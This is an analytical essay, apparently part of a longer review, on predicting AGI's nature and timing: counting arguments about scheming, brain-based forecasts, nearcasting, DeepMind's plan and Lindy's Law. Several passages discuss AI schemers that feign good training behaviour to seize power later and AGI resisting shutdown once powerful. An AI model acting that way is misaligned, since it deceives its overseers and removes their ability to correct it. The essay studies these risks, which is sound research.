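*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence evolved to serve an organism's needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it values. This is a reason to think clever minds with pointless goals are less likely, at least among minds that evolved, but it does not show that they are impossible. The thesis is still useful against anyone who assumes that enough intelligence would make an AI good.

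### Counting the goals that training could produce

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a counting argument that does take training into account. A schemer is an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in each training session, a model that scores highly without scheming must have a fairly specific goal, such as getting the coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer's goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, since power would help with any of these. On this argument, far more of the goals that fit good performance belong to schemers, so training should be expected to produce one, other things being equal.

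Carlsmith doubts this strict version, partly because, as Thorstad also objected, training need not pick goals at random, just as factories can build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and training a very large model may take more than a million. Carlsmith invented the ratio, but the example shows that a modest amount of selection can outweigh an enormous difference in numbers.

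It is also unclear whether to count individual possibilities or categories of them. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican because he prefers it. Without knowing his taste, we might give equal weight to each cuisine rather than to each restaurant. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* similarly groups an AI's possible goals by how training would produce them. One category is the goal of scoring highly, and another is goals that merely went along with high scores. Weighting these categories equally would give very different odds from weighting every imaginable goal equally.

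Carlsmith therefore relies on a "hazy" version of the argument, which he admits is informal and unprincipled. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to expect otherwise. Taking other arguments into account, he estimates a probability of about 25% that a model trained with basic present methods would be a schemer, if it were somewhat better than humans, pursued goals coherently and understood its own situation.

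### Why neural networks learn to add

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such sums and 19,999 possible answers to each. The examples fix only 992 answers, so almost every table of answers that fits them would get only about one in 20,000 of the other sums right, yet networks do learn to add numbers they have never seen.

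Bad networks do exist, and researchers have deliberately produced some that fit their training examples almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new ones. The internal numbers of such networks are often similar to those of good ones, yet ordinary training doesn't produce them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid and put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

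The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that the parody counts possible behaviours when it should count settings of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network does. Many settings can produce the same behaviour. For example, a machine could have ten switches. If the first two are both on, the other eight select one of 256 useless tables of answers. Otherwise the other eight have no effect and the machine adds correctly. Only one of its 257 possible behaviours (0.4%) is correct addition, but 768 of its 1,024 settings (75%) produce it. Someone counting settings would therefore predict that the machine will probably add correctly.

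There is some evidence that real networks resemble this machine. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that randomly chosen parameters would produce behaviour equivalent to a trained network's. They did this by changing the trained network's parameters in many random directions and measuring how far they could go before its behaviour changed noticeably. For a small language model, the chance was about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. In a test with image classifiers, a network deliberately trained to do badly on new pictures occupied a smaller share of the parameter space than a normal one. This fits the idea that networks learn general rules partly because general rules take up more of that space. Scherlis and Belrose are unsure how close their estimates are to the true values, and they think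 training probably does not sample networks in exact proportion to the space they take up.

So counting can work if one counts parameter settings, but nobody has measured how many of those settings produce schemers. Simplicity might favour schemers. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that "pursue whatever goal happens to be in memory" is a shorter specification than "be helpful", and nearly everything it could produce is unhelpful. But a schemer has to keep working out when to cooperate and when to strike. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning disadvantages schemers more than their simpler goals help them.

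In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith also replied that if all we know is that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems sensible to give any particular resident a small probability of being the murderer, and a critic of indifference needs to explain why. He also questioned how much success on new examples tells us about scheming, since a network that can add only the sums it has seen fails on new ones, whereas a schemer can pass every new test because passing serves its goal. Matthew Barnett, another participant, agreed with Belrose and Pope that the counting argument is weak, but he thought a 0.1% probability of scheming was far too confident because developers might reward scheming by mistake.

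Barnett's worry suggests that counting is better used as a starting point, to be revised with evidence about training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* takes this approach. It combines how far each motive would lead an AI to act in ways that training reinforces with other considerations, including the number of scheming goals, the influence of human writing and the disadvantage of extra reasoning. Under this model, three kinds of motive suit training equally well: seeking reward or something close to it, scheming, and a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn high reward. Choosing between them requires more facts about how developers train and test AI.

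### Models that tell jokes

Language models now provide a test of the claim about humour. Chatbots make puns, recognise sarcasm and explain jokes. They also apologise, flatter people and write convincingly about grief. Yudkowsky's reasoning implies that a newly created kind of mind would be very unlikely to show so many human traits.

Yudkowsky's claim about humour concerned aliens, which would not have learned from our writing, so strictly the chatbots do not refute it. A model trained to predict human text has to predict jokes too, so training strongly favours systems that can reproduce human humour. The share of humorous minds among all possible minds is irrelevant to such a system. But this defence removes most of the method's value for predicting AGI. The method was attractive because it seemed usable without knowing how AGI will be built. If an antiprediction fails whenever the builders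 use human data, we need to know how they will build AGI before we can apply it.

Yudkowsky and Soares still expect AIs trained by methods like today's to have preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* objects that their arguments are not based on evidence. The jokes are evidence that a trained system can behave much more like a human than a count of possible minds would suggest, but they do not show what it will try to achieve. A model might joke because jokes often follow certain remarks in its training text, because users rate funny answers highly, or because it wants people to trust it until it has more power. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues more generally that different motives can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards.

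Belrose and Pope are suspicious of talk about hidden motives. They think an AI's "goal" is a description of patterns in its behaviour, and that even a system with a part that explicitly scores plans may not have a corresponding aim as a whole. Their example is a hospital system that generates plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If it searched through more plans, they argue, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, but it would not start plotting against lawyers. They also accept, however, that a difference in goals must show up as a difference in behaviour in some possible situation. On either view, then, the important question is how the model would behave in situations nobody has yet observed, such as a real chance to escape human control. Ordinary conversation is weak evidence about that.

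The human traits may also matter less as training changes. According to *The behavioral selection model*, what current models learned from human text still strongly influences their behaviour, even after reinforcement learning, but this influence will probably weaken as developers train models more heavily on results. An AGI might still joke like a human but get most of its goals from the later training.

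## Using the human brain as a guide

The human brain is the one kind of general intelligence we can study, though nobody can list all the minds that could exist. It proves that a physical system can do the full range of human intellectual work. Some researchers think it also reveals a lot about how AGI will learn and what it will want.

### What the brain shows about any AGI

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses very little power, so general intelligence is possible in a small, low-powered machine. This is true however people build AGI, but the first AGI may still need a data centre because its builders may know only much less efficient methods.

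The brain also shows that a single design can learn many kinds of work. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that eight billion people have basically the same brain design. Someone learning to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within a few hours, without needing a different kind of brain. So engineers could in principle build one system that teaches itself each new type of work. They might instead build a collection of specialised systems, which would also be an AGI if it covered all human intellectual work.

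Human ability is not a natural upper limit either. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's skull, and nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second. Byrnes lists several ways a machine could do better, such as having more neurons, running faster, and making copies of itself that pool what they learn. People can copy any trained program, so at least the last advantage doesn't depend on imitating the brain.

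These are all claims about what AGI could be like. To use the brain to predict what AGI *will* be like, someone has to argue that its builders will end up using the brain's methods.

### Byrnes's argument for a simple learning algorithm

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI, meaning AGI that uses the main learning and decision algorithms of the human brain, whether engineers copy or reinvent them. His argument starts with the cortex, the wrinkled outer layer that handles most complex thought. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all regions of the cortex run much the same algorithm, and Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes this "cortical uniformity" as a popular idea in the field. Even its supporters accept that regions differ somewhat, but if the regions for seeing and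 speaking work in largely the same way, engineers need to discover one algorithm instead of hundreds.

Byrnes also thinks the cortex learns from scratch, meaning that it produces little useful output at birth, like an artificial neural network with random parameters, and becomes useful only by learning. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2022) supports this with data on newborns, the uniformity of the cortex, and evidence that some brain circuits scramble signals partly at random before passing them on. A region that receives scrambled signals cannot have inborn knowledge of what each one means, so it has to learn their meanings. Byrnes is unsure whether most neuroscientists would agree. One reader objected that the brain is already learning while it grows its first connections, so the line between its starting state and what it learns is partly a matter of taste.

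The genome has to contain the instructions for building a brain. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth two bits, or roughly 775 megabytes. If a brain has 100 trillion connections, recording a single bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times as much. The genome can therefore only supply rules for growing and learning, not a list of what an adult brain knows.

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six or seven million years ago, which left evolution little time to add complicated new machinery. Humans later invented farming, computers and rockets without any further change to the brain's basic design, though none of these resembles a task on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that human intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", that LLMs lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it.

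The genome argument is good evidence that people acquire most of their knowledge by learning, but weaker evidence that the learning algorithm is simple. Even a program of a few megabytes can be extremely hard to write without knowing how it works. In a reply to Byrnes's essay, one critic wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet they took many years of research to develop. The critic also thinks the brain looks far more complex than an LLM.

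Researchers also disagree about what changed between other animals and humans. Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, proposes that rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans each have a different architecture for sending feedback through the brain, which would make the human brain more than an enlarged version of an older one. In nine of ten mammal species, the density of ion channels, the pores that carry electrical signals across a cell's membrane, follows the same rule. Human neurons have fewer channels than the rule predicts, and Wack thinks this frees energy for long-distance connections.

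Wack's article makes a proposal but does not test it. If the proposal is right, the cortical algorithm alone would not be enough, because the brain's wiring and timing would also matter. Byrnes partly accepts this. In a 2020 discussion, he wrote that human intelligence also needs suitable connections between regions, as well as signals from outside the cortex that mark things such as speech as worth attending to. He and Wack disagree mainly about how much of this extra design there is.

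### The learning part and the steering part

An algorithm that learns from scratch needs a signal for which results are good. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus. The learning subsystem builds a world model and makes plans. The steering subsystem contains inborn drives such as hunger, pain and the social instincts, and supplies the reward.

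*My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025) describes brain-like AGI as a variation, not yet invented, on "actor-critic model-based" reinforcement learning. In a system of this kind an actor proposes what to do, a critic estimates how well things will go, and a world model predicts what each plan would lead to. The standard learning signal is

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*),

where *r* is the reward the system has just received, *V*(*s*) is how good the critic expected the previous situation to be, *V*(*s*′) is how good the new one looks, and *γ* discounts the future. When *δ* is positive, things have gone better than expected and the system becomes more likely to act that way again. If the reward is always zero and the critic's estimates start at zero, *δ* is always zero too, and the system never comes to prefer anything.

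Byrnes thinks the same is true of people. In his view, a hunger striker's wish to eat and wish for freedom both ultimately come from inborn drives, though the striker may feel that the first is a mere urge and the second comes from reason. Reason can work out how to win freedom, but without some drive a person would care no more about freedom than about ironing banknotes. As evidence, he mentions that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting as well as aggression.

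This leads to a property claim about AGI's motives. Engineers could reproduce the learning part of the brain without the steering part, and the resulting AGI could match human intelligence while having none of the instincts behind human kindness. Byrnes expects the learning part to be easier to reproduce. The cortex's job is to predict and plan well, so whatever it does usefully should have an explanation that engineers can follow. An instinct might exist only because it helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499, in which case it would have no simple explanation.

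The developers of a brain-like AGI would have to write a reward function, and Byrnes doubts that they will know what to put in it. At first they could try an obvious reward function, switch the system off if it misbehaved, and try again, but this would stop working once the system was powerful enough to resist. He expects such a system to scheme against people unless its developers use techniques that nobody has invented yet. One possible remedy is to give the AGI something like human social instincts. His main worry is that those instincts may make people behave well only because they live among others of similar speed and power.

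Byrnes's prediction is about reinforcement-learning agents, so it does not automatically apply to LLMs, which learn a great deal by imitating human text. If the first AGI is an LLM, the division of the brain into two parts will be little help in predicting the AGI's motives.

### From an obscure idea to superintelligence

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that AGI which thinks as well and as fast as a human will need about as much computing power as one consumer gaming graphics card, both to train and to run. He also expects the new paradigm to need 1,000 times less training computation than LLMs used in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would mean about 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips, for a couple of weeks. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second each, ten H100s would perform 1.2 × 10²²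 operations in two weeks, which is close to the 2 × 10²² estimate.

Byrnes bases his estimates largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and estimates of how much it computes vary enormously. By Moravec's estimate of 10 trillion operations per second, a brain performs about 10²² operations in thirty years, close to Byrnes's figure. By Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶, it performs about 2 × 10²⁵, as many as training GPT-4 took. We therefore can't tell from the brain whether training an AGI would take little compute.

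Byrnes also estimates that once the new paradigm does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take 0 to 30 more person-years of research and no more than about two calendar years. He says the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap. His analogy is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far above human level takes little more. There is also no reason for a system that doesn't imitate people to stall at the human level. Byrnes adds that anything preventing it from becoming superintelligent would probably also have kept it from doing useful intellectual work.

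If he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method is known, and monitoring large data centres would do little to stop them. The system might become superintelligent before its makers have sold it to anyone, or even used it much themselves.

The critic who compared LLMs to a 30-page guide expects a slower rise. Long before the algorithm can run on a gaming card, somebody will probably have an inefficient version, and companies with huge data centres will run it on far more hardware. That version might already be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before superintelligence can run on such a card. Developers could also combine it with LLMs or train it partly by imitation, even though brains imitate much less. The critic estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more computing to go from skilled human to strongly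 superhuman play.

Byrnes replies that a slow rise requires a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove, and he can't see what it would be. The critic can reasonably point to the work of turning an algorithm 1,000 times less efficient than the brain into one that matches it. Byrnes thinks the huge neuroscience literature would make this quick, but nobody has yet shown that engineers can use it this way.

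Byrnes says AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away, but that it could be less or more. He can be vague about the date and specific about the research effort because the 30 person-years start only after somebody has found the main idea. He doesn't think the difference between 5 and 25 years matters much for what people should do now, since they should plan for both. But being specific doesn't make his other claims better supported. He doesn't defend the graphics-card figure in the essay, and the person-years estimate depends mostly on the simple core, which nobody has found.

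### The same evidence with a different conclusion

Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, used much of the same evidence in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). He argued that people learn nearly all their mental skills, and that the genome supplies only the learning machinery, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple inborn circuits. Yet he concluded that deep learning was already on the right track. He expected AGI to arrive around when people could train artificial networks with computing power similar to the brain's. He also expected its abilities to come mainly from what it had learned and from its hardware, with new architectures adding comparatively little.

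In later essays Cannell argued that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency, which would leave less room for a sudden leap on cheap hardware. He also expected AIs to think in fairly human ways, because people would train them on the products of human thought. When critics pointed out that LLMs were weak at planning, he attributed this mostly to limited computing power and expected developers to fix it soon.

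Their disagreement depends on whether the brain's learning algorithm is much better than the ones engineers already have. The genome would be just as small and the cortex just as uniform if the brain used something close to deep learning, so neither fact settles the question. LLM progress since 2015 fits Cannell's prediction better, because it has come largely from more data and computing power.

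*My research agenda and work* takes a third position, between these two. It uses neuroscience to predict "loosely brainlike AGI", in which developers add missing human-like abilities to LLMs. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the discoveries behind LLMs as a family tree, from the neural networks of the 1950s through modern deep learning in about 2010 to the transformer, the architecture of today's LLMs, in 2017. One can compare the positions by asking which of these discoveries AGI would share with LLMs. Loosely brainlike AGI would share all of them, while Byrnes's version would probably branch off before the transformer. According to the essay, AGI will very likely at least use neural networks, because the brain is one and is generally intelligent.

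A common objection to all such reasoning is that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. Birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but engineers achieved it with propellers and jets. They might build AGI that has just as little in common with the brain.

Byrnes's version of brain-like AGI avoids part of this objection because it copies only the main algorithms, just as an aeroplane's wing produces lift like a bird's but has no feathers. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (Byrnes, 2020), he gives the example of some thirty neurons that control a lobster's stomach. After decades of work, scientists still cannot fully explain how these neurons produce their regular rhythm, but a programmer can produce one with a single line of code.

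This is a good reason to think engineers could build a brain-like AGI without understanding every neuron. It doesn't show that AGI has to be brain-like, or that a brain-like AGI will come first. Unlike aircraft designers, who had no working alternative to the wing, AI developers already have LLMs.

### How Byrnes's view has held up

Byrnes said in 2025 that LLMs would not become superintelligent, "not soon, not ever", although he allowed that he could be wrong. He gave the example that they would never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. At the end of that year he still guessed that LLMs would plateau before reaching AGI, but admitted that they had not yet plateaued.

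In June 2026 Byrnes withdrew the word "plateau". He now thinks LLMs may keep improving at some things while always remaining bad at others that matter, just as chess programs get better every year without becoming able to take over the world. This changed his wording more than his position. The following year's *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), published on 4 December, repeats his account of the cortex and its undiscovered algorithm with only "minor updates".

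Byrnes doubts LLMs because of how they learn. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to copy created one of their own, but an LLM trained on text without grammar would not start writing grammatically. *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that LLMs get most of their knowledge from imitating human text, and that reinforcement learning adds far less information per hour of computing.

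The small addition can still matter a great deal. Byrnes gives the example of a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will solve it once in 10²⁰ attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 95% per step, the model will solve it about 36% of the time. Byrnes would not call this a new way of solving the problem, since the model could already take every step. But an improvement this large means that a model can depend mostly on imitation and still do things that no person has done.

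Byrnes discussed some of the mathematical results that LLMs had produced by mid-2026. He thought mathematicians could understand them quickly using ideas they already had, whereas AlphaZero had rebuilt and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of Go within days. He maintained that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that LLMs never will. A few months later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used in 2025 as an example of a problem that can go unsolved for a very long time. The proof is evidence against a strict reading of his claim, but it doesn't refute the claim altogether, because a computer can check each step of a proof, while someone running a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was right.

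Byrnes's prediction about research has done worse. In 2025 he expected LLMs to remain ordinary productivity tools, comparable to programming software. METR's finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic counts against this. Byrnes could answer that improving LLMs faster is different from inventing the paradigm that replaces them. Still, if LLMs already speed up AI research, they may well help find any new paradigm.

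### Whether LLMs already resemble the brain

If LLMs had come to represent language as brains do, that would favour Cannell's view that engineers are already using something like the brain's methods. Researchers test this by giving the same sentences to people in a brain scanner and to a model. They fit a formula that predicts the brain's response from the model's internal activity, then try it on sentences that they left out. The usual measure is

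brain score = correlation between predicted and actual responses / highest correlation the noisy data allow.

If the correlation is 0.3 and the noise in the scans allows at most 0.4, the score is 0.75.

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compares language models of eight sizes with the human brain's language regions at 34 points during training. The match improved mainly as the models learned the rules of language, and was less closely related to their growing ability to reason and use knowledge about the world. Once models became better than people at predicting the next word, further improvement no longer went with a closer match. Larger models were also not reliably more brain-like after the researchers accounted for the greater number of internal features available for making predictions.

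High scores can also be misleading. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues re-examined three sets of brain recordings used in an influential earlier study. Brain signals change slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar readings. When researchers divide the sentences at random into fitting and test sets, many test sentences have a close neighbour in the fitting set. With this kind of split, a formula based only on how close together the readings were in time predicted them better than the LLMs did. In one of the datasets, sentence length and position also accounted for the surprisingly good scores of untrained models.

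These studies still support some real similarity in how trained models and brains represent language, but they don't show that the two learn in the same way. Two students can arrive at the same understanding of grammar, one from a textbook and the other by growing up with the language. The comparisons also mainly cover the brain's language regions, and people with severe damage there can often still do arithmetic and solve logical problems. Even if the match in those regions were perfect, we couldn't infer anything from it about an AI's drives, because drives in people depend on the brainstem and hypothalamus.

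## Reasoning from present systems, and when the date changes the answer

Researchers can also study existing AI systems and ask what an AGI built the same way would be like. This gives them something concrete to experiment on. But their conclusions rest on the assumption that people will build AGI that way, which is more plausible for some arrival dates than for others.

### Christiano's case for studying prosaic AGI

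In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for studying "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built by extending present machine-learning methods, without a fundamentally new idea about intelligence. He put the chance that the first AGI would be of this kind at more than 10%. He thought that chance was enough, without a firm prediction, to make prosaic AGI the main subject of alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to do what people want.

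Christiano expected that developers would most likely use reinforcement learning to make a prosaic AGI better than humans, which requires a reward that a computer can calculate. Profit is easy to calculate, but an AI that maximised it might outcompete human firms at influencing governments and extorting money as well as at making cheap goods. Nobody knew how to write a reward for pursuing what people value.

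He thought researchers could start on this problem without waiting for AGI, because existing ideas for solving it depended only weakly on details such as the network's architecture. Even if everything depended on such a detail, not knowing it would reduce the expected value of the research only by a limited factor. Suppose AGI could use any of several architectures, each needing its own safety method, and the most likely one has a 40% chance of being used. Research on a method for that architecture then has a 40% chance of being useful. Knowing the architecture in advance would raise this to 100%, making the research two and a half times as valuable on average. In general, knowing the detail multiplies the expected value of the research by at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely possibility.

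One reader asked whether *p* should be the probability of the least likely possibility, since advance knowledge would help most in that case. Christiano replied that he meant the average benefit, but agreed that an unlucky researcher could achieve far less than one who had known what to work on. The bound is reassuring only if *p* is fairly large. With twenty equally likely architectures, knowing the right one could make research twenty times as valuable.

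Christiano's other main reason was about timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment research is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later, and early AI is more likely to be prosaic. If someone gives early arrival a 20% chance but counts it ten times as heavily, it gets 71% of the total weight. So a researcher could sensibly spend most of their time on prosaic AGI because research does the most good there, even while thinking that prosaic AGI will probably never exist.

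Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought nobody could make a prosaic AGI safe. Christiano answered that such claims are very hard to establish because they have to cover every method anyone might try. If the claim was true, he wanted strong evidence for it soon, because people would have to coordinate to avoid disaster.

### Nearcasting

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took a similar approach to strategy in 2022. He was struggling to decide which projects to fund, because many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. He proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions by assuming that powerful AI will arrive in a world much like today's, for example because it is developed soon and with present methods.

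Karnofsky's own nearcast is about an imaginary company called Magma, which has good reason to think it could build, within about a year, an AI capable of automating scientific research. Magma trains its models by approving or disapproving of what they do on a wide range of tasks, and it understands little of what happens inside them. It can delay releasing a system by 6 to 24 months to make it safer. These details make it possible to ask what Magma should do with the extra months, a question that would be hard even to pose about an unknown kind of AI arriving at an unknown time.

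Karnofsky saw the scenario as a starting point from which planners could ask how a later world would differ. He also thought early arrival deserved special attention because people would have the least time to react. If planners repeated the exercise as the world changed, they could learn from how their conclusions changed.

He said he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight, and thought its conclusions would deserve much less trust than good work in the natural sciences. His scenario also implied a faster jump from today's world to a transformed one than he expected. The usefulness of a nearcast depends heavily on which features one takes seriously. Similarly, one can reasonably predict that the world will get warmer over the coming decades without being able to say whether it will rain on a given day next month.

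One reader objected that the name "nearcasting" borrowed credit from nowcasting, which has a record of success and regular feedback, and suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The objection is fair, because pollsters can regularly compare their figures with a real election, while planners who repeat a nearcast learn only that they have changed their minds, not whether they were right to. Karnofsky himself did not consider this a good feedback loop, only better than most of what was available.

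### A safety plan that assumes the present paradigm

Google DeepMind now plans in a similar way. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that the most advanced AI will continue to come from the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. The company therefore wants safety measures it could put in place at any time, in case highly capable AI arrives soon.

The plan defends this assumption mainly for the years up to 2030. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. According to a study the plan cites, developers would have enough electricity, chips and data in 2030 for a run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The plan also argues that any rival paradigm would start far behind in expertise and investment, and that developers have little reason to look for one while the present one keeps improving.

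If progress stalled, much of DeepMind's planned research would lose its purpose, but the danger would also shrink. A new paradigm would be worse, because many of the plans "will no longer be appropriate" and DeepMind would have to rethink its approach.

DeepMind defines the current paradigm broadly, as learning and search that use large amounts of computing and data, with algorithms that make this more efficient. A successor to LLMs could easily fit that description. This breadth makes the assumption that the paradigm will continue more likely to be true, but it also means we can infer less about AGI from it. We can still usefully infer that a system that learns by trial will need some signal of which actions are good, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives priority to helping people judge the actions of systems more capable than themselves. That need would arise with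 many architectures.

### When the answer depends on the date

Christiano, Karnofsky and DeepMind all describe what AGI would be like *if* it came soon or by present methods. To turn these descriptions into predictions, we also need to know how likely those conditions are. The strongest objection to leaving the date open is that what AGI is like may depend on when it comes.

The overall chance that AGI has some feature is the average of its chances of having that feature given each possible arrival time, weighted by how likely each time is.

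Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of AGI being built from LLMs is 0.9 if it arrives in the first of three periods, 0.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Anna expects AGI early and gives the periods probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ben expects it late and gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Their overall chances that AGI will be built from LLMs are:

- Anna: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.71
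- Ben: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.39

Anna and Ben disagree only about when AGI will arrive, and so Anna thinks it will probably be built from LLMs while Ben thinks it probably won't. But both would give a probability of 0.95 to any feature that AGI has a 0.95 chance of having, whichever period it arrives in.

The date also makes little difference when a claim's probabilities under different arrival dates are close. The overall probability always lies between the lowest and the highest of them, so if they range from 0.90 to 0.95, disagreement about dates cannot change it by more than five percentage points. The claim that AGI will have a world model is probably of this kind, since the theorem behind it makes no assumption about how people build the agent. The claim that AGI will seek reward is more sensitive to the date, because the evidence for it comes from one way of training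 LLMs.

Beliefs about what kind of AGI will be built also affect beliefs about when it will arrive. Suppose Anna becomes convinced that AGI will not be built from LLMs. She had put the chance of a non-LLM AGI at 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 in the first period and 0.29 across all three periods, so her probability of early arrival should fall from 60% to 21%. Someone who says that LLMs will never become AGI has usually implied an opinion about dates, even if they claim not to have one.

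### If AGI needs a new paradigm

Forecasters do base their dates on the methods they expect to lead to AGI. Sarma and colleagues call the question of whether scaling up present methods will be enough "arguably the central disagreement" in AGI forecasting. People who think it will be enough tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think deep learning needs a few specific improvements put it in the 2030s or 2040s, and those who think a more radical change is needed may put it in the 2050s or later. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who believes LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence, said in 2024 that getting there would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

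In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that the need for a new paradigm should not make people feel safe. He used Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will on average last about as long again as it already has. The transformer was nine years old, so the rule implies a wait of about nine more years for an equally important discovery. Modern deep learning dates from about 2010, so the expected wait for a discovery on that scale is about sixteen years. Alexander calculated a 25% chance of a discovery as big as the transformer within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within five.

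The arithmetic is right. Suppose we are at a random point in the wait between two discoveries. There is a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter of it. If nine years are at least three-quarters of the wait, the whole wait is at most twelve years and at most three remain. The philosopher Toby Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the general formula. If *t*₀ years have passed already, the chance that the wait will last at least *r* more years is

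*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *r*).

The astrophysicist Richard Gott used the same reasoning on a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He predicted that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

The formula gives very different answers depending on how big a discovery AGI needs. The table applies it to four of the landmarks that Alexander lists, counting from 2026:

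| Discovery as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer neural networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

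Anyone who accepts a 25% chance of a new transformer by 2029 on these grounds must also accept a 25% chance that it won't arrive until after 2053. On this reasoning, needing a new paradigm makes the date later and much more uncertain.

The next new paradigm might also fail to lead to AGI. If only half of such discoveries led there, to take another invented number, the 25% would fall to about 12%. Even the right discovery would take time to develop. Alexander points out that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling up, and that companies now have enough computing power to do this quickly. That is a good reply about delay, but it doesn't address the chance that the discovery is the wrong one.

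A deeper problem is that the formula is meant for people who know nothing else. Ord notes that this version of the rule depends on "knowing exactly nothing" and generally stops holding once we learn more. Alexander largely agrees. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, he recommends Lindy's Law only as a default for "true ignorance" and says it is better to understand the process itself. He applies the rule to the present trend in AI progress, which he dates from 2019, and gets a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

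Alexander thinks what we know about AI research points to a shorter wait than Lindy's Law suggests, because the number of researchers has grown very fast and AI will increasingly help them, so he treats the law's estimate as an upper bound. But Astral Codex Ten also argues that the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, which would lengthen the wait, and DeepMind's plan makes much the same point. Alexander expects companies to try the alternatives they already know of within months if LLMs stop improving. If Byrnes is right, however, LLMs will keep getting better at some things while remaining unable to do others, so they may never stall obviously enough to force companies to look elsewhere.

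A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* used a different argument to reach a more cautious figure. A training run using as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, cost roughly $200,000 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Many more groups will be able to experiment on that scale. The commenter thought cheaper computing and growing research investment should not, by themselves, raise anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above about 25%, although the progress of LLMs was a reason to go higher.

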